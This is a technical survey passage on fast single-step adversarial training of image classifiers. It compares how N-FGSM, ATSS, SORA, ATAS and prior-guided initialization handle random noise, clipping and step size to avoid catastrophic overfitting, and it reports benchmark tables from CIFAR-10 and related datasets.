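De Jorge and colleagues developed N-FGSM after asking whether the noise should count as part of the attack. This variant uses wider noise and does not clip around the clean image. It trains on perturbations larger than FGSM's and does not collapse at ε = 8/255, which suggests that making the perturbation smaller is not the only way a random start helps.

If the noise counts toward the perturbation budget ε, more noise leaves less room for the gradient step. Earlier methods limited this effect by keeping the noise within ε.

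If we instead treat the noise as data augmentation, the perturbation budget applies around the noisy image, and the noise uses none of it. A step of length ε from that image stays within the allowed box, so it needs no clipping, however large the noise is.

Without clipping, the network trains on images that an attacker with a budget of ε could not make from the clean original. This does not inflate the reported robustness, because the test attacks still stay within ε of the clean image. It could lower accuracy on clean images, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

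### Clipping and the effective step size

The effective step size, with which de Jorge and colleagues measured how much of the step survives clipping, is

$$\alpha_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\|\delta_{\text{full}}-\delta_{\text{random}}\|_2}{\|x\|_2}, \qquad \delta_{\text{random}}=\psi(\eta), \quad \delta_{\text{full}}=\psi\big(\eta+\alpha\, s\big)$$

Here s is the vector of gradient signs at the noisy image, and ψ either clips or does nothing. Dividing by the length of the image makes the measure depend on how bright the image is. The table below divides by √d instead, which gives exactly α for an unclipped step. Its values are calculated for a step of 8/255 followed by clipping at ε = 8/255, in units of 1/255, assuming that the gradient signs do not depend on the noise.

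| Noise width k | Mean displacement after clipping | Effective step size after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5ε | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| ε | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 2ε | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 3ε | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 4ε | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Without clipping, both quantities would be 8 in every row.

De Jorge and colleagues measured the same decline in the effective step size, and their training results were consistent with it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, networks trained with clipping were less robust under PGD-50-10 than those trained without it, and the gap grew as the noise widened. At k = 4ε, the clipped perturbations still have a calculated root mean square of 7.3/255, but they move the image only 2/255 along the gradient signs, so they consist mostly of noise. Training on noise alone gave some protection against small perturbations but little against larger ones.

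### Noise width against step length

Removing the clipping is not enough if the noise is too narrow relative to the step size. De Jorge and colleagues varied the noise width and the step size at ε = 8/255, without clipping around the clean image. They trained an 18-layer ResNet for 30 epochs, with three seeds per setting. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-50-10.

| Noise width k | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
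|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 85.52% / 44.14% | 81.54% / 47.93% | 82.81% / 0.00% |
| ε | 85.03% / 44.44% | 81.57% / 48.16% | 77.32% / 49.68% |
| 2ε | 84.49% / 44.44% | 80.58% / 48.12% | 76.49% / 49.77% |

A larger step makes the network more robust until training collapses, and wider noise raises the step size at which this happens. With k = ε, a step of 10/255 (1.25ε) gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 12/255 (1.5ε) gave zero. Zhao and colleagues, who also used unclipped noise up to ε, saw almost the same failure in a different set-up. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 48.53% with a standard step of 10/255 to 0.01% with 12/255.

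Once the noise is wide enough to prevent the collapse, widening it further hardly changes robustness. At a step size of 8/255, robust accuracy stays within a quarter of a percentage point as the noise becomes four times as wide.

The shape of the noise distribution also seems to matter little. When de Jorge and colleagues replaced uniform noise with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, robust accuracy changed by at most about 0.2 points anywhere in the grid.

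Without any noise, lengthening the step did not help, and robust accuracy stayed at zero. N-FGSM therefore does not succeed simply because it trains on larger perturbations. RS-FGSM did not benefit from larger perturbations either. When de Jorge and colleagues raised its training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 but still tested at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 46.08% to zero. (The main text of their paper says that RS-FGSM already fails at 8/255, but the detailed results show the collapse only from 10/255.)

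### What remains of the smaller-perturbation explanation

The perturbation's expected size is easy to calculate when there is no clipping. Each coordinate moves by ηᵢ + αsᵢ. The square of this sum has three parts: the noise squared, which averages k²/3; the step squared, which is α²; and the cross term 2αsᵢηᵢ, which averages zero if the sign does not depend on the noise. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_{\text{N-FGSM}}\|_2^2 = d\left(\frac{k^2}{3}+\alpha^2\right).$$

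De Jorge and colleagues combine this result with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's Lemma 1 in their Theorem N.2. For any ε > 0 and each method's default settings, the theorem orders the expected squared lengths as follows:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{7}{3}\,d\,\varepsilon^2}_{\text{N-FGSM}} \;>\; \underbrace{d\,\varepsilon^2}_{\text{FGSM}} \;>\; \underbrace{\tfrac{101}{128}\,d\,\varepsilon^2}_{\text{RS-FGSM}}$$

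The proof needs the same independence assumption as Lemma 1. If the step always had the opposite sign to the noise, the default N-FGSM perturbation would have a mean square of only ε²/3 per coordinate, below FGSM's. Real networks seem to be far from this case, since de Jorge and colleagues' estimates from random draws came very close to the formula.

Applying the formula to their training runs gives a stricter test than the theorem, because only some of those runs collapsed. Steps and calculated sizes are in units of 1/255.

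| Noise width k | Step | Root mean square | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.0 | 0% |
| 0.5ε | 8 | 8.3 | 47.93% |
| 0.5ε | 10 | 10.3 | 0% |
| ε | 10 | 11.0 | 49.68% |
| 2ε | 8 | 12.2 | 48.12% |
| ε | 12 | 12.9 | 0% |
| 2ε | 10 | 13.6 | 49.77% |

No threshold on perturbation size separates the training runs that collapsed from those that did not. With a step of 10/255, training collapsed for the smallest of the three perturbations but not for the two larger ones. With a step of 8/255, adding a little noise made the perturbation 4% larger and prevented the collapse.

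The distance between the final image and the point where the attack computes its gradient cannot explain the results either. That distance is 8/255 per coordinate for both plain FGSM and N-FGSM with a step of 8/255, but only FGSM collapsed.

These results contradict Andriushchenko and Flammarion's claim that a random start helps only by reducing the perturbation's size. They are consistent with the evidence that a sufficiently short step prevents collapse without noise. The grid supports a limited version of the size argument, because for a given noise width, training fails beyond a certain step length. The results are also consistent with the idea that single-step training collapses when the loss stops being locally linear, and they suggest that noise can help keep it linear.

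### Equal length, different directions

A year earlier, *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* had tested the size explanation by keeping the perturbation's length fixed. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli computed an RS-FGSM perturbation with a given step, then stretched it to the length of an FGSM perturbation. A shorter step leaves proportionally more noise in the result, so changing the step changes the stretched perturbation's direction but not its length. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255. The table gives calculated values for displacement and spread in units of 1/255. Spread is the standard deviation across coordinates.

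| Step before stretching | Mean displacement | Spread | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 34.23% |
| 4 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 36.36% |
| 6 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 36.40% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 10.09% |
| FGSM, no noise | 8.0 | 0 | 0% |

All five perturbations have a root mean square of 8/255, but only the two closest to the gradient signs led to collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli concluded that a perturbation's direction matters as well as its length. However, more noise lowered robust accuracy. At the best checkpoint, the network trained with a step of 2/255 reached 34.05%, compared with 43.8% for a step of 6/255.

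The mean displacement does not have to be small to prevent collapse. This experiment alone can't show that, because the mean displacement also falls as the share of noise rises, but another of their experiments does. They removed the clipping from RS-FGSM with a step of ε, which makes it N-FGSM with k = ε. Training did not collapse, even though the mean displacement was the full 8/255 and the root mean square was 9.2/255. The calculated spread, 4.6/255, was about the same as for the stretched perturbation with a step of 6/255.

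With five seeds and the best checkpoint from each run, removing the clipping raised robust accuracy from 43.57 ± 0.30% to 47.56 ± 0.37%. It also raised the largest budget without collapse from 8/255 to 11/255. Random signs at the full ε did as well as uniform noise, reaching 47.65 ± 0.52%.

Removing the clipping lowered clean accuracy from 86.35% to 82.66%, a loss of 3.7 points, and raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points. When de Jorge and colleagues lengthened an unclipped step from 6/255 to 8/255 with k = ε, clean accuracy fell by a similar 3.5 points and robust accuracy rose by 3.7. Removing the clipping also increases the mean displacement from 6/255 to 8/255. The two experiments used different training schedules, so the agreement may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that clipping lowers robustness mainly by shortening the move along the gradient signs.

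### Noise on the image

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached nearly the same method while trying to make GradAlign faster. They first penalised differences between the network's outputs on an attacked clean image and an attacked noisy image, which took about half as long as GradAlign and worked slightly better. They then dropped the penalty and trained on a weighted mixture of the two attacked images. Collapse became less of a problem as the noisy image received more weight, and using only the noisy image worked about as well as the penalty.

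Niu and colleagues call the result NoiseAug. It adds noise to the image, computes an FGSM step from there, clips that step to ε, and trains on the noisy image plus the clipped step. Because only the step is clipped, the noise uses none of the ε budget, and a nominal step of 1.25ε always ends up exactly ε long. With their chosen noise, uniform up to 3ε, NoiseAug is in effect N-FGSM with slightly wider noise than de Jorge and colleagues' default.

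The table gives their results at ε = 8/255 with five seeds. Training time is relative to ordinary training without attacks.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.50% | 45.34% | 42.86% | about 2 |
| GradAlign | 80.68% | 47.14% | 43.76% | about 8 |
| NoiseAug | 80.54% | 48.16% | 44.48% | about 2 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.64% | 50.62% | 47.26% | about 11 |

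Niu and colleagues also gave NoiseAug a random start inside the clipped perturbation, which brings back the cancellation while keeping the noise on the image. Robust accuracy fell from 48.16% to 46.36%, and clean accuracy rose from 80.54% to 82.38%. The two runs may differ in more than the random start, because an earlier version of the paper, *Noise Augmentation Is All You Need For FGSM Fast Adversarial Training* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, reported identical figures for the random start but compared them with a run that used Gaussian noise. In both versions, however, the random start lowers robust accuracy by about two points. This is more direct evidence for Zhao and colleagues' argument than their own measurements on a fixed network, because it comes from training.

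### Why noise might keep the loss linear

The noise does not seem to help by making the training images more varied, although both groups describe it as data augmentation. Niu and colleagues tried three other augmentations with FGSM at ε = 16/255: Cutout (which blanks out part of an image), Mixup (which blends two images) and CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another). All three ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, compared with 29.40% for NoiseAug. They did reduce robust overfitting, which noise hardly did.

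Niu and colleagues instead attribute the effect to local linearity, which they measure by gradient alignment, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did. During FGSM training, alignment was higher with NoiseAug but not with the other augmentations. We can't tell from this whether higher alignment prevented collapse or resulted from avoiding it, since networks that collapse lose alignment anyway. Their results from ordinary training are more informative, because catastrophic overfitting doesn't occur without an attack. Noise on the images kept alignment higher throughout ordinary training too.

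The small four-filter network suggests how this could work. When Niu and colleagues repeated that experiment, plain FGSM training again produced a noise-amplifying edge detector, but GradAlign and NoiseAug did not. If every training image already contains noise, a filter that amplifies it disturbs the network's predictions throughout training, so gradient descent should tend to move away from such a filter.

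De Jorge and colleagues offer a similar explanation, arguing that strong noise during training prevents the loss surface from becoming strongly curved. They plotted the loss of trained networks along the FGSM direction and a random direction. The surface was strongly curved for FGSM and RS-FGSM networks that had collapsed, and close to linear for N-FGSM and GradAlign networks. Tramèr and colleagues had instead used a random step to escape curvature that was already present.

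### Does N-FGSM lower clean accuracy?

Zhao and colleagues accept that N-FGSM prevents collapse but attribute its low accuracy on clean images to its perturbations of up to 24/255. De Jorge and colleagues had already argued that N-FGSM's clean accuracy is similar to GradAlign's and that noise does much less harm than a longer gradient step.

The two papers' measurements agree better than their conclusions do. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

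| Training method | De Jorge and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Zhao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Zhao and colleagues, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.05% | 82.33% | 79.27% |
| GradAlign | 81.90% | 81.46% | 78.48% |
| N-FGSM | 80.58% | 80.27% | 77.21% |
| Ten-step PGD | 80.71% | 80.22% | 77.17% |

De Jorge and colleagues trained for 30 epochs with three seeds, and Zhao and colleagues trained for 60 epochs without reporting variation between runs. In all three columns, N-FGSM is two to three and a half points below RS-FGSM and a little over one point below GradAlign. The gap to GradAlign is consistent, but small enough that "similar" is a fair description.

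The comparison with PGD training is the strongest evidence against Zhao and colleagues' explanation. Ten-step PGD never moves a coordinate by more than 8/255, yet its clean accuracy is within 0.15 points of N-FGSM's in every column, so a maximum of 24/255 is not needed to explain accuracy at this level. RS-FGSM has higher clean accuracy but is less robust. In Zhao and colleagues' ResNet runs, it scored 42.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 43.33% for N-FGSM and 45.61% for PGD training.

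De Jorge and colleagues also found that clean accuracy does not follow the maximum perturbation. The next table gives results from their set-up, with the calculated displacements and maxima in units of 1/255.

| Training attack | Mean displacement | Maximum | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, k = 2ε, step 6 | 6 | 22 | 84.49% | 44.44% |
| RS-FGSM, step 10 | 6.9 | 8 | 84.05% | 46.08% |
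| GradAlign, step 8 | 8 | 8 | 81.90% | 48.14% |
| N-FGSM, k = 2ε, step 8 | 8 | 24 | 80.58% | 48.12% |
| N-FGSM, k = ε, step 10 | 10 | 18 | 77.32% | 49.68% |

With a step of 6/255, N-FGSM has slightly higher clean accuracy than RS-FGSM, even though N-FGSM's largest perturbation is almost three times as large. As the mean displacement grows, clean accuracy falls and robust accuracy rises. RS-FGSM follows the same trend, so its higher clean accuracy and lower robustness probably have the same cause.

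Widening the noise also lowers clean accuracy, but by less than lengthening the step does. In de Jorge and colleagues' grid, widening the noise from 0.5ε to 2ε at a step of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by about one point, while lengthening the step from 6/255 to 10/255 at k = 2ε lowered it by eight. Niu and colleagues found that widening the noise from ε to 3ε reduced clean accuracy by 1.3 points, and going from 3ε to 4ε reduced it by another 1.8. AutoAttack accuracy was practically the same at ε and 3ε, so at this budget noise wider than necessary lowers clean accuracy without improving robustness.

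One result supports Zhao and colleagues. Their method adjusts the step for each image and also leaves the total perturbation unclipped, but it keeps the noise within ε. With the adjustment switched off and the step fixed at 10/255, it reached 81.54% clean accuracy, higher than the 80.27% they report for N-FGSM, which uses wider noise and a shorter step. This comparison does not isolate the effect of noise width, because they trained N-FGSM with the settings from its original paper and code. De Jorge and colleagues obtained 77.32% with the same noise width and step as the fixed-step run, so the training set-up alone can change clean accuracy by about four points, three times the difference between the fixed-step run and N-FGSM.

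## Choosing the start or the step size so that they do not oppose each other

N-FGSM leaves the noise opposing the step in half the coordinates but removes the clipping that makes this harmful. Other methods are designed to reduce the opposition, either by adapting the length of the step or by replacing the random start with one that is likely to point the same way as the step. Most of them also change something else, so a better result may not come from less cancellation.

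### Matching the step to the noise

Zhao and colleagues proposed adaptive similarity step size (ATSS) to remedy the cancellation they had described. ATSS uses a longer step for images whose noise opposes the gradient signs and a shorter one for images whose noise agrees with them. The noise is uniform up to ε, and ATSS does not clip the total perturbation to ε.

Let r be the noise divided by ε, so that each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and let s be the vector of gradient signs at the noisy image. ATSS compares the two vectors by their Euclidean distance and the cosine of the angle between them:

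$$D = \|r-s\|_2, \qquad C = \frac{r\cdot s}{\|r\|_2\,\|s\|_2}.$$

It then standardises both numbers, presumably over the images in a batch, and adds them into one similarity score S, which sets the step size:

$$S = -\frac{D-\operatorname{mean}(D)}{\operatorname{std}(D)} + \frac{C-\operatorname{mean}(C)}{\operatorname{std}(C)}, \qquad \alpha = (1-\beta S)\,\alpha_0.$$

The standard step α₀ is 10/255, and β, which controls how strongly the score affects the step, is 0.04.

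For a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine is close to zero. If the gradient signs do not depend on the noise, the cosine's standard deviation is 1/√3072, or about 0.018. The next table gives calculated values for two unusual images, with cosines two standard deviations above and below zero. A batch of 128 contains about three images at least this extreme on each side. Steps and displacements are in units of 1/255.

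| | Aligned noise | Opposed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine C | +0.036 | −0.036 |
| Distance D | 63.0 | 65.0 |
| Similarity score S | +3.9 | −3.9 |
| Step size | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Mean displacement from the noise | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| Total mean displacement | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Total with a fixed step of 10 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

Even in these images, the noise opposes the step in about 48% of the coordinates in one and 52% in the other. With a fixed step, the second image's mean displacement would be only about 0.3/255 smaller than the first's, but ATSS makes it almost 3/255 larger.

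The standardisation causes this overcorrection. Without it, a cosine of 0.036 would change the step by only about 0.14%. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the scores a standard deviation of 1, however little the images differ. Across all images, the step has a calculated standard deviation of 0.8/255, while the noise shifts the mean displacement by only 0.08/255. A β of about 0.004 would offset the noise.

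The standardisation subtracts the average, so it also removes the effect on the step size of any opposition that all images share. If the noise opposed the step equally in every image, ATSS would still use an average step of α₀. The lost displacement that Zhao and colleagues measured for RS-FGSM is shared in this way. ATSS restores it by omitting the clipping, as N-FGSM does.

### Training with the adaptive step

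In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, ATSS did better than the other single-step methods under every multi-step attack. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 after 60 epochs at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 82.33% | 45.22% | 42.60% | 21 min |
| N-FGSM | 80.27% | 46.50% | 43.33% | 21 min |
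| ATSS | 81.78% | 47.91% | 44.65% | 22 min |
| Ten-step PGD | 80.22% | 48.55% | 45.61% | 103 min |

ATSS had a smaller lead over N-FGSM on a VGG19 network, where it reached 41.19% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM reached 40.67%. Its lead under ten-step PGD was 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

Setting β to zero fixes the step size at 10/255 and changes nothing else, so it is the right control for the adaptive step.

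| β | Clean accuracy | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.54% | 46.56% |
| 0.02 | 81.65% | 47.77% |
| 0.04 | 81.78% | 48.53% |
| 0.06 | 81.81% | 47.58% |
| 0.20 | 82.61% | 0.70% |

The adaptive step gained two points at β = 0.04. This value of β was chosen for its score in this table, and the same score appears in the main comparison, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. The collapse at β = 0.20 fits the earlier finding that ATSS fails when its standard step α₀ is 12/255 instead of 10/255. By calculation, almost a third of the images get a step longer than 12/255 at β = 0.20.

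Zhao and colleagues conclude from another ablation that distance and cosine work best together. Under ten-step PGD, cosine alone gave 47.39%, distance alone 47.51%, and both together 48.53%. But the two measures are nearly redundant, with a calculated correlation of 0.97 (after reversing the sign of the distance), so adding them almost doubles the score. Leaving one out therefore has about the same effect as halving β, and the result at β = 0.02, 47.77%, is close to both single-measure results.

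If the gain over a fixed step holds up over several seeds, it is evidence that varying the step between images can help, but it is weak evidence about cancellation because ATSS changes the step ten times as much as the noise would justify. A random start alone hardly varies how far a whole image moves along the gradient signs, and ATSS adds this variation. Zhao and colleagues did not run a control that assigns the same set of step lengths to images at random, which would show whether the similarity score matters.

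### SORA and the curvature of the loss

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues designed against epsilon overfitting, takes no account of whether the noise and step agree. It adapts the longest allowed step to the curvature of the loss. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Add uniform noise between −ε and ε to each image and compute the gradient signs there.
2. Draw a separate step length for every coordinate, uniformly between 0 and the current limit α*.
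3. Move each coordinate by its step length along its gradient sign. Clip only to valid pixel values.
4. Update the weights on the resulting images, and extend the backward pass to the input to obtain the gradient there.
5. Compare the new gradient with the one from the first operation, and use the result to set α* for the next batch.

The comparison in the last operation rests on a quadratic model of the loss. Along the gradient signs s, the slope at the noisy image is ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient g. If g′ is the gradient after the step, the slope there is s·g′. The ratio

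$$v = \frac{s\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

is 1 if the slope has not changed, 0 at the peak of the loss and negative beyond the peak. Under the quadratic model, the slope falls in proportion to the distance, so if a step of length α leaves a ratio v below 1, the peak is at α/(1 − v). SORA replaces α in this expression with a constant α₀ = 0.02, or about 5/255, and never lets the limit exceed 2ε:

$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big) \quad\text{if } v<1, \qquad \alpha^* = 2\varepsilon \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

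At ε = 8/255, the limit is 16/255 as long as the slope keeps at least 68% of its initial value. It falls to about 10/255 if half the slope remains, and to 5/255 if none does. Because the ratio from a single batch is noisy, SORA uses a moving average in which the newest batch counts for 5%. The limit therefore comes from earlier batches and slightly older model weights. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by noting that the model weights change little in one update and that a collapse affects all images together.

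On CIFAR-10, the upper limit on the step size stayed at 2ε except in a few early batches. Drawing a step uniformly between 0 and 2ε is the same as taking a fixed step of ε and adding uniform noise between −ε and ε. For most of that training, SORA is therefore N-FGSM with noise up to ε and more independent noise added after the gradient is computed. The calculated mean displacement is 8/255, equal to ε, and the root mean square is 10.3/255. No coordinate can end farther than 24/255 from its clean value, the same maximum as for N-FGSM.

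The limit did change throughout training on PathMNIST, the tissue images used in the earlier ablation. Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with N-FGSM and AAER on PathMNIST and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. AAER adds a penalty to N-FGSM when an attack step lowers the loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
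|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% / 0.42% | 15.98% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% / 1.90% | 49.38% / 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% / 1.89% | 48.26% / 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% / 35.54% | 57.26% / 18.56% |

Each method used one set of hyperparameters for all datasets, which favours methods that adjust themselves. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the competing methods. They report that either no setting worked well on PathMNIST or one that did considerably lowered performance on other datasets.

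SORA's gain on PathMNIST seems to come from shortening the step when the loss curves downward. Less cancellation cannot explain it. N-FGSM does not clip either, so it keeps its full mean displacement, yet it lost nearly all its robustness on the same dataset. Removing SORA's adaptive limit also did far more damage than removing its random step lengths.

### Other adaptive steps

A 2021 method by Kim, Lee and Lee also uses the loss along the step. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as measuring the loss at several points in the direction of the gradient and using the results to choose the step length. These measurements need extra forward passes. In the paper's comparison, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 0.61 hours with this method and 0.22 hours with RS-FGSM.

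The network trained this way had 88.83% clean accuracy but only 37.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.95% for RS-FGSM. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* reports almost the same results for Kim, Lee and Lee's method, with 90.29% clean accuracy and 37.15% under AutoAttack. High clean accuracy with low robustness suggests that the chosen steps were often short. The method did not always prevent a collapse. A ResNet-18 trained with it on CIFAR-100 ended at 1.09% accuracy under AutoAttack.

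Huang and colleagues' own method, ATAS, chooses each image's step size from its gradient norm. They had found that images with large gradients are more likely to cause catastrophic overfitting. To test this, they ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average gradient norm during an RS-FGSM run, then trained new networks on subsets of the ranking with the same number of updates. No network collapsed at a step size of 10/255. At larger step sizes, the networks trained on the images with the largest gradients collapsed first.

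ATAS therefore gives these images shorter steps. It keeps a moving average vᵢ of the squared gradient norm for each image i and sets

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, c = 0.01 and γ/c = 16/255. An image with almost no gradient gets a step of nearly 16/255, one with an average gradient norm of 0.01 gets 8/255, and one with a norm of 0.03 gets 4/255.

Huang and colleagues first added this adaptive step-size rule to RS-FGSM without changing the random start. A wide 28-layer ResNet had lost all its robustness in their ordinary RS-FGSM run, but with the rule it trained without a collapse. The average step was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed step of 8/255 they compared it with.

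ATAS replaces the random start because random starts weaken the attack on images with short steps. The displacement formula supports this, giving a mean displacement of only 3.5/255 for an RS-FGSM step of 4/255 at ε = 8/255. ATAS instead starts each image from its perturbation in the previous epoch, an idea from an earlier method called ATTA. Short steps in the same direction can then add up over several epochs until a coordinate reaches the edge of the box.

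ATTA uses the same start as ATAS with a fixed step, so the three methods separate the two changes fairly well:

| Training method | Start | Step | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | Random | Fixed | 42.95% | 0.00% |
| ATTA | Previous epoch | Fixed | 42.51% | 46.84% |
| ATAS | Previous epoch | Adaptive | 45.38% | 48.72% |

Changing the start did not make the smaller network more robust, but it prevented the collapse in the larger one. The adaptive step then added 2.9 and 1.9 points. The comparison of starts is less controlled than the comparison of steps, because each older method used the default step size from its own paper.

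Zhao and colleagues list ATAS among the methods whose noise and step cancel each other, though this applies mainly to the first epoch and the occasional epochs in which ATAS resets its stored perturbations. They also found ATAS less robust than RS-FGSM under AutoAttack (40.98% compared with 42.60%), whereas Huang and colleagues found it more robust. The ranking evidently depends on the training set-up.

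### Starting from an earlier perturbation

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* relies mainly on the choice of start to prevent collapse. Jia and colleagues noticed that two-step PGD training did not collapse in their experiments, and that its second step can be seen as FGSM from an adversarial start. To avoid computing the first step, they reused perturbations from earlier in training. The three versions of their method, FGSM-PGI, start from the previous batch's perturbations, the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch, or a running sum of that image's gradient signs.

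If an image's gradient signs change little between epochs, its last perturbation already points the way the next step will go. Suppose that the step is ε long, that the first perturbation starts from zero, and that each sign changes from one epoch to the next with probability p. A coordinate whose sign persists stays at the edge of the box. If the sign changes, the step only brings the coordinate back to zero, and the next step takes it to an edge again. In the long run, the calculated mean displacement is

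$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+p}.$$

With a reused perturbation as the start, the average perturbation size is 0.91ε if one gradient sign in ten changes. It falls to 0.75ε, the same as RS-FGSM with a full step, if a third of the signs change, and to 0.67ε if each sign is equally likely to change or stay the same. Reusing a perturbation therefore reduces cancellation only if the signs are reasonably stable.

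FGSM-PGI also adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared distance between the network's outputs at the starting and final perturbations. The penalty increased training time from 51 to 73 minutes. Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs with each start, both with and without the penalty. Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint, then at the last one.

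| Start | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07% / 0.00% | 46.80% / 46.80% |
| Previous batch | 43.30% / 42.08% | 47.47% / 47.17% |
| Previous epoch | 43.39% / 42.84% | 47.94% / 46.83% |
| Running sum | 43.99% / 43.26% | 49.00% / 49.00% |

Most of FGSM-PGI's advantage over RS-FGSM comes from the penalty. With a random start, the penalty alone prevented the collapse and raised the best result by almost ten points. Reusing perturbations along with the penalty added another 0.7 to 2.2 points at the best checkpoint.

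Without the penalty, the reused starts prevented a collapse, but the six-point lead at the best checkpoint exaggerates their effect on robustness. The random-start run had collapsed by about epoch 74, and the learning rate fell only at epochs 100 and 105. Its best checkpoint therefore came before the final stage of training, which would also explain its low clean accuracy of 73.81%, compared with about 86% for the others. In Zhao and colleagues' 60-epoch comparison, where RS-FGSM did not collapse, the running-sum version scored only 0.35 points higher under AutoAttack.

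The previous-batch start is the most informative about cancellation. Its perturbations belong to other images, so their signs should agree with the new gradient in only about half the coordinates, unless the images share a common pattern. By the formula above, it should then lose more displacement than RS-FGSM with a full step. Yet without the penalty it did almost as well as the previous-epoch start, which is much more likely to agree with the step. Agreement between start and step is therefore unlikely to have prevented the collapse.

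The running-sum version is also hard to interpret. In the published equations, each new sign has a weight of 1, and the accumulated older signs are multiplied by 0.3. The older signs can then contribute at most 0.43, which is too little to reverse a new one. The sum therefore always has the newest sign, so this version is identical to the previous-epoch start. The difference of about one point between them must come from variation between runs or from an implementation that departs from the equations.

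Jia and colleagues also support their starts with a theoretical bound. It puts the expected Euclidean length of the perturbation at no more than ε/√d, but a perturbation with even one coordinate at ε is longer than that. The bound does not describe the training attack, because it assumes that the final perturbation stays within a Euclidean distance of ε from the start, and a step of size ε in more than one coordinate already exceeds that distance.

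A follow-up, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), keeps the reused start and the penalty and adds averages of earlier network weights with different decay rates. Any gain of the full method over a random start could therefore come from at least three changes.

### Universal perturbations as starts

Storing a perturbation for each training image takes memory, about 154 million numbers for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, Jia and colleagues used only the previous-batch version, and Huang and colleagues shrank the stored perturbations from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels.

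A stored perturbation may no longer match its image, because training programs usually crop and flip images at random in every epoch. ATTA and ATAS apply the same crops and flips to the perturbation. Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that without such matching, the stored perturbation is a universal one, which works for an image and all its altered versions. They therefore used universal perturbations as starts. One version shares a single perturbation among all images, another uses one for each class, and a third chooses them by the image's features. A single shared perturbation for CIFAR-10 takes only 3,072 numbers to store.

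A universal perturbation raises the loss for many images, so it should agree with their gradients somewhat more often than noise does, though the agreement could be slight. If all gradient coordinates have the same magnitude, a perturbation that matches 55% of the signs gives a tenth of FGSM's linear gain while still opposing the step in 45% of the coordinates. Pan and colleagues report a better balance of robustness, computation and memory on three datasets. The lower memory use comes from sharing perturbations, but a gain in robustness would not by itself show that there is less cancellation. That would also require measuring how well the starts and steps agree.

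A structured start need not tend to agree with the step. *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2020) gives each class output a random weight and moves the image to increase the weighted sum. Because the weights do not depend on the correct label, this start can agree with the attack on some images and oppose it on others. It made almost no difference to robustness on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under PGD was 45.25% with ordinary random noise, 44.05% after one such move from the noise and 45.57% after two. The extra gradients raised training time from 26 minutes to 41 and 55 minutes, respectively.

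## How robustness changes with radius, schedule and dataset

Training with a clipped random start can reduce robustness in two ways. The clipped noise may only weaken the training attack, which leaves the network a few points less robust than it could have been, or training may collapse, which leaves it with almost no robustness. It can be hard to tell from a published average which of these happened, because a collapse in one run out of three gives an intermediate score, and so does a checkpoint saved before a collapse.

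### Budgets at which nothing collapses

De Jorge and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation budgets, with three seeds per budget. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10 at the training budget.

| Budget ε | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 78.64% | 79.43% | 79.47% |
| 4/255 | 67.11% | 66.12% | 67.09% | 68.29% |
| 6/255 | 56.33% | 54.87% | 56.62% | 58.85% |
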